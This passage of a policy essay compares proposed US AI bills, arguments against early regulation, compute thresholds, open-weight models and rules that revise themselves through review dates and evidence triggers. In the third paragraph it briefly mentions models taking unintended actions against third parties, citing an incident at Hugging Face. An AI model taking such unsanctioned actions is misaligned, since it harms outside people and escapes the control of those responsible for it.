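Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It therefore places few requirements on developers whose models look harmless, which limits the harm done by false alarms. But the public depends heavily on the evaluators, because if they underestimate a model, the bill has no general standard that would still protect people.

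Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This approach relies most heavily on a single estimate of the model's danger. If the regulator's estimate is too low, a dangerous model goes on sale with official approval, and if it is too high, the public loses a useful product. Approval before release also does not by itself address harm from a model that only the company's staff are using.

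The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a victim of an incident like the one at Hugging Face could seek compensation. Liability has the advantage that nobody has to estimate an ability beforehand, but a developer who is too optimistic will not be careful enough to avoid the harm.

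Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in that period, so the first inspectors would examine models that can finish tasks 32 times as long as today's. A bill that gives inspectors access and lets them choose the tests would stay useful longer than one that names particular tests, which would probably be out of date before it took effect.

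### The case against regulating early

Clark's experience with GPT-2 made him wary of strict rules. In 2024 he wrote that "Policy is a ratchet", because governments seldom give up a power once they have it. He had come to disagree with proposals to license AI development, hinder large open models and create agencies to check compliance. His example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he thinks discouraged people from building reactors. He preferred a few measures useful in any future, above all government programmes to measure what AI can do.

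Early rules also burden small developers more than large ones. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 0.004% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $20 million. A fixed compute threshold also covers smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $50 million in 2023, and each dollar buys 49% more computing every year, the same run would cost about $15 million in 2026.

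Developers who publish a model's weights cannot see who uses the model or withdraw it, so a duty to monitor its use may amount to a ban on publishing weights. That would be a loss, because outside researchers can study open models freely and small firms can build on them without paying a large developer. But misjudging an open model is also so serious because nobody can withdraw it. Developers of open models therefore have a strong case for lighter duties after release, but a weaker one for lighter testing beforehand.

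A government can also misuse the power to delay a model. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* reports that OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of business customers because the Trump administration had asked it to, and that Anthropic had earlier withdrawn its Fable model in response to the government. The article warns that an increasingly authoritarian government could use such requests to influence how models describe the world. Officials have less room to do this when delays depend on a published test with a published limit than when they depend on private requests.

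Recent history does not fully support Clark's claim about ratchets. The United States revoked its reporting rule for models above 10^26 FLOP. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, and its legislators agreed to extend some small-firm exemptions to somewhat larger firms, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Both governments loosened their rules within a few years, but neither did so because it had learned that a particular ability was less dangerous than people had feared. The American rule was revoked after a change of president, and the European delay mainly gave companies and regulators more time to prepare. Rules that depend on politics can loosen even when the evidence supports tightening them.

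### Rules that can loosen as well as tighten

One reply to the case against early rules is to include ways to revise them. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing entirely and regularly reviewing which hardware the controls should cover. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when someone discovers an important new ability or a new way to improve a model after its release.

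A review date works best if the rule lapses unless officials renew it and publish their reasons. Those who want to keep the rule must then justify it, which answers much of Clark's objection. However, a rule can also lapse during a political quarrel unrelated to AI.

A trigger instead ties changes in a rule to evidence. The simplest trigger for a compute threshold is a ratio. A law could cover any model that took more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest known run, which today would mean about 10^26 FLOP. Models would drop out automatically as the largest run grew. But a model that can find serious flaws in software remains dangerous after someone builds a better one, unless defenders have used the time to repair the flaws. Regulators could therefore sensibly use a ratio to choose which models to inspect most closely, but it would be a poor guide to which models are harmless.

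A regulator could relax a restriction on an ability once equally capable models had been widely available for a year and studies designed to find harm had found little. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-2, when it considered how little the last increase in model size added to the text's credibility and which rival models were already in circulation. The regulator could tighten a restriction when an evaluator confirms a dangerous ability, or when a new scaffold takes an old model past the limit. It makes sense to require more evidence for loosening than for tightening, because months without a known incident are weak evidence of safety. Some restrictions will therefore last longer than they need to.

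The EU's experience suggests that watching for the triggers and acting on them is harder than writing them. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and an internal note listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and European governments had also asked for an update. Yet in April, four months before enforcement began, the Commission had still not committed to one.
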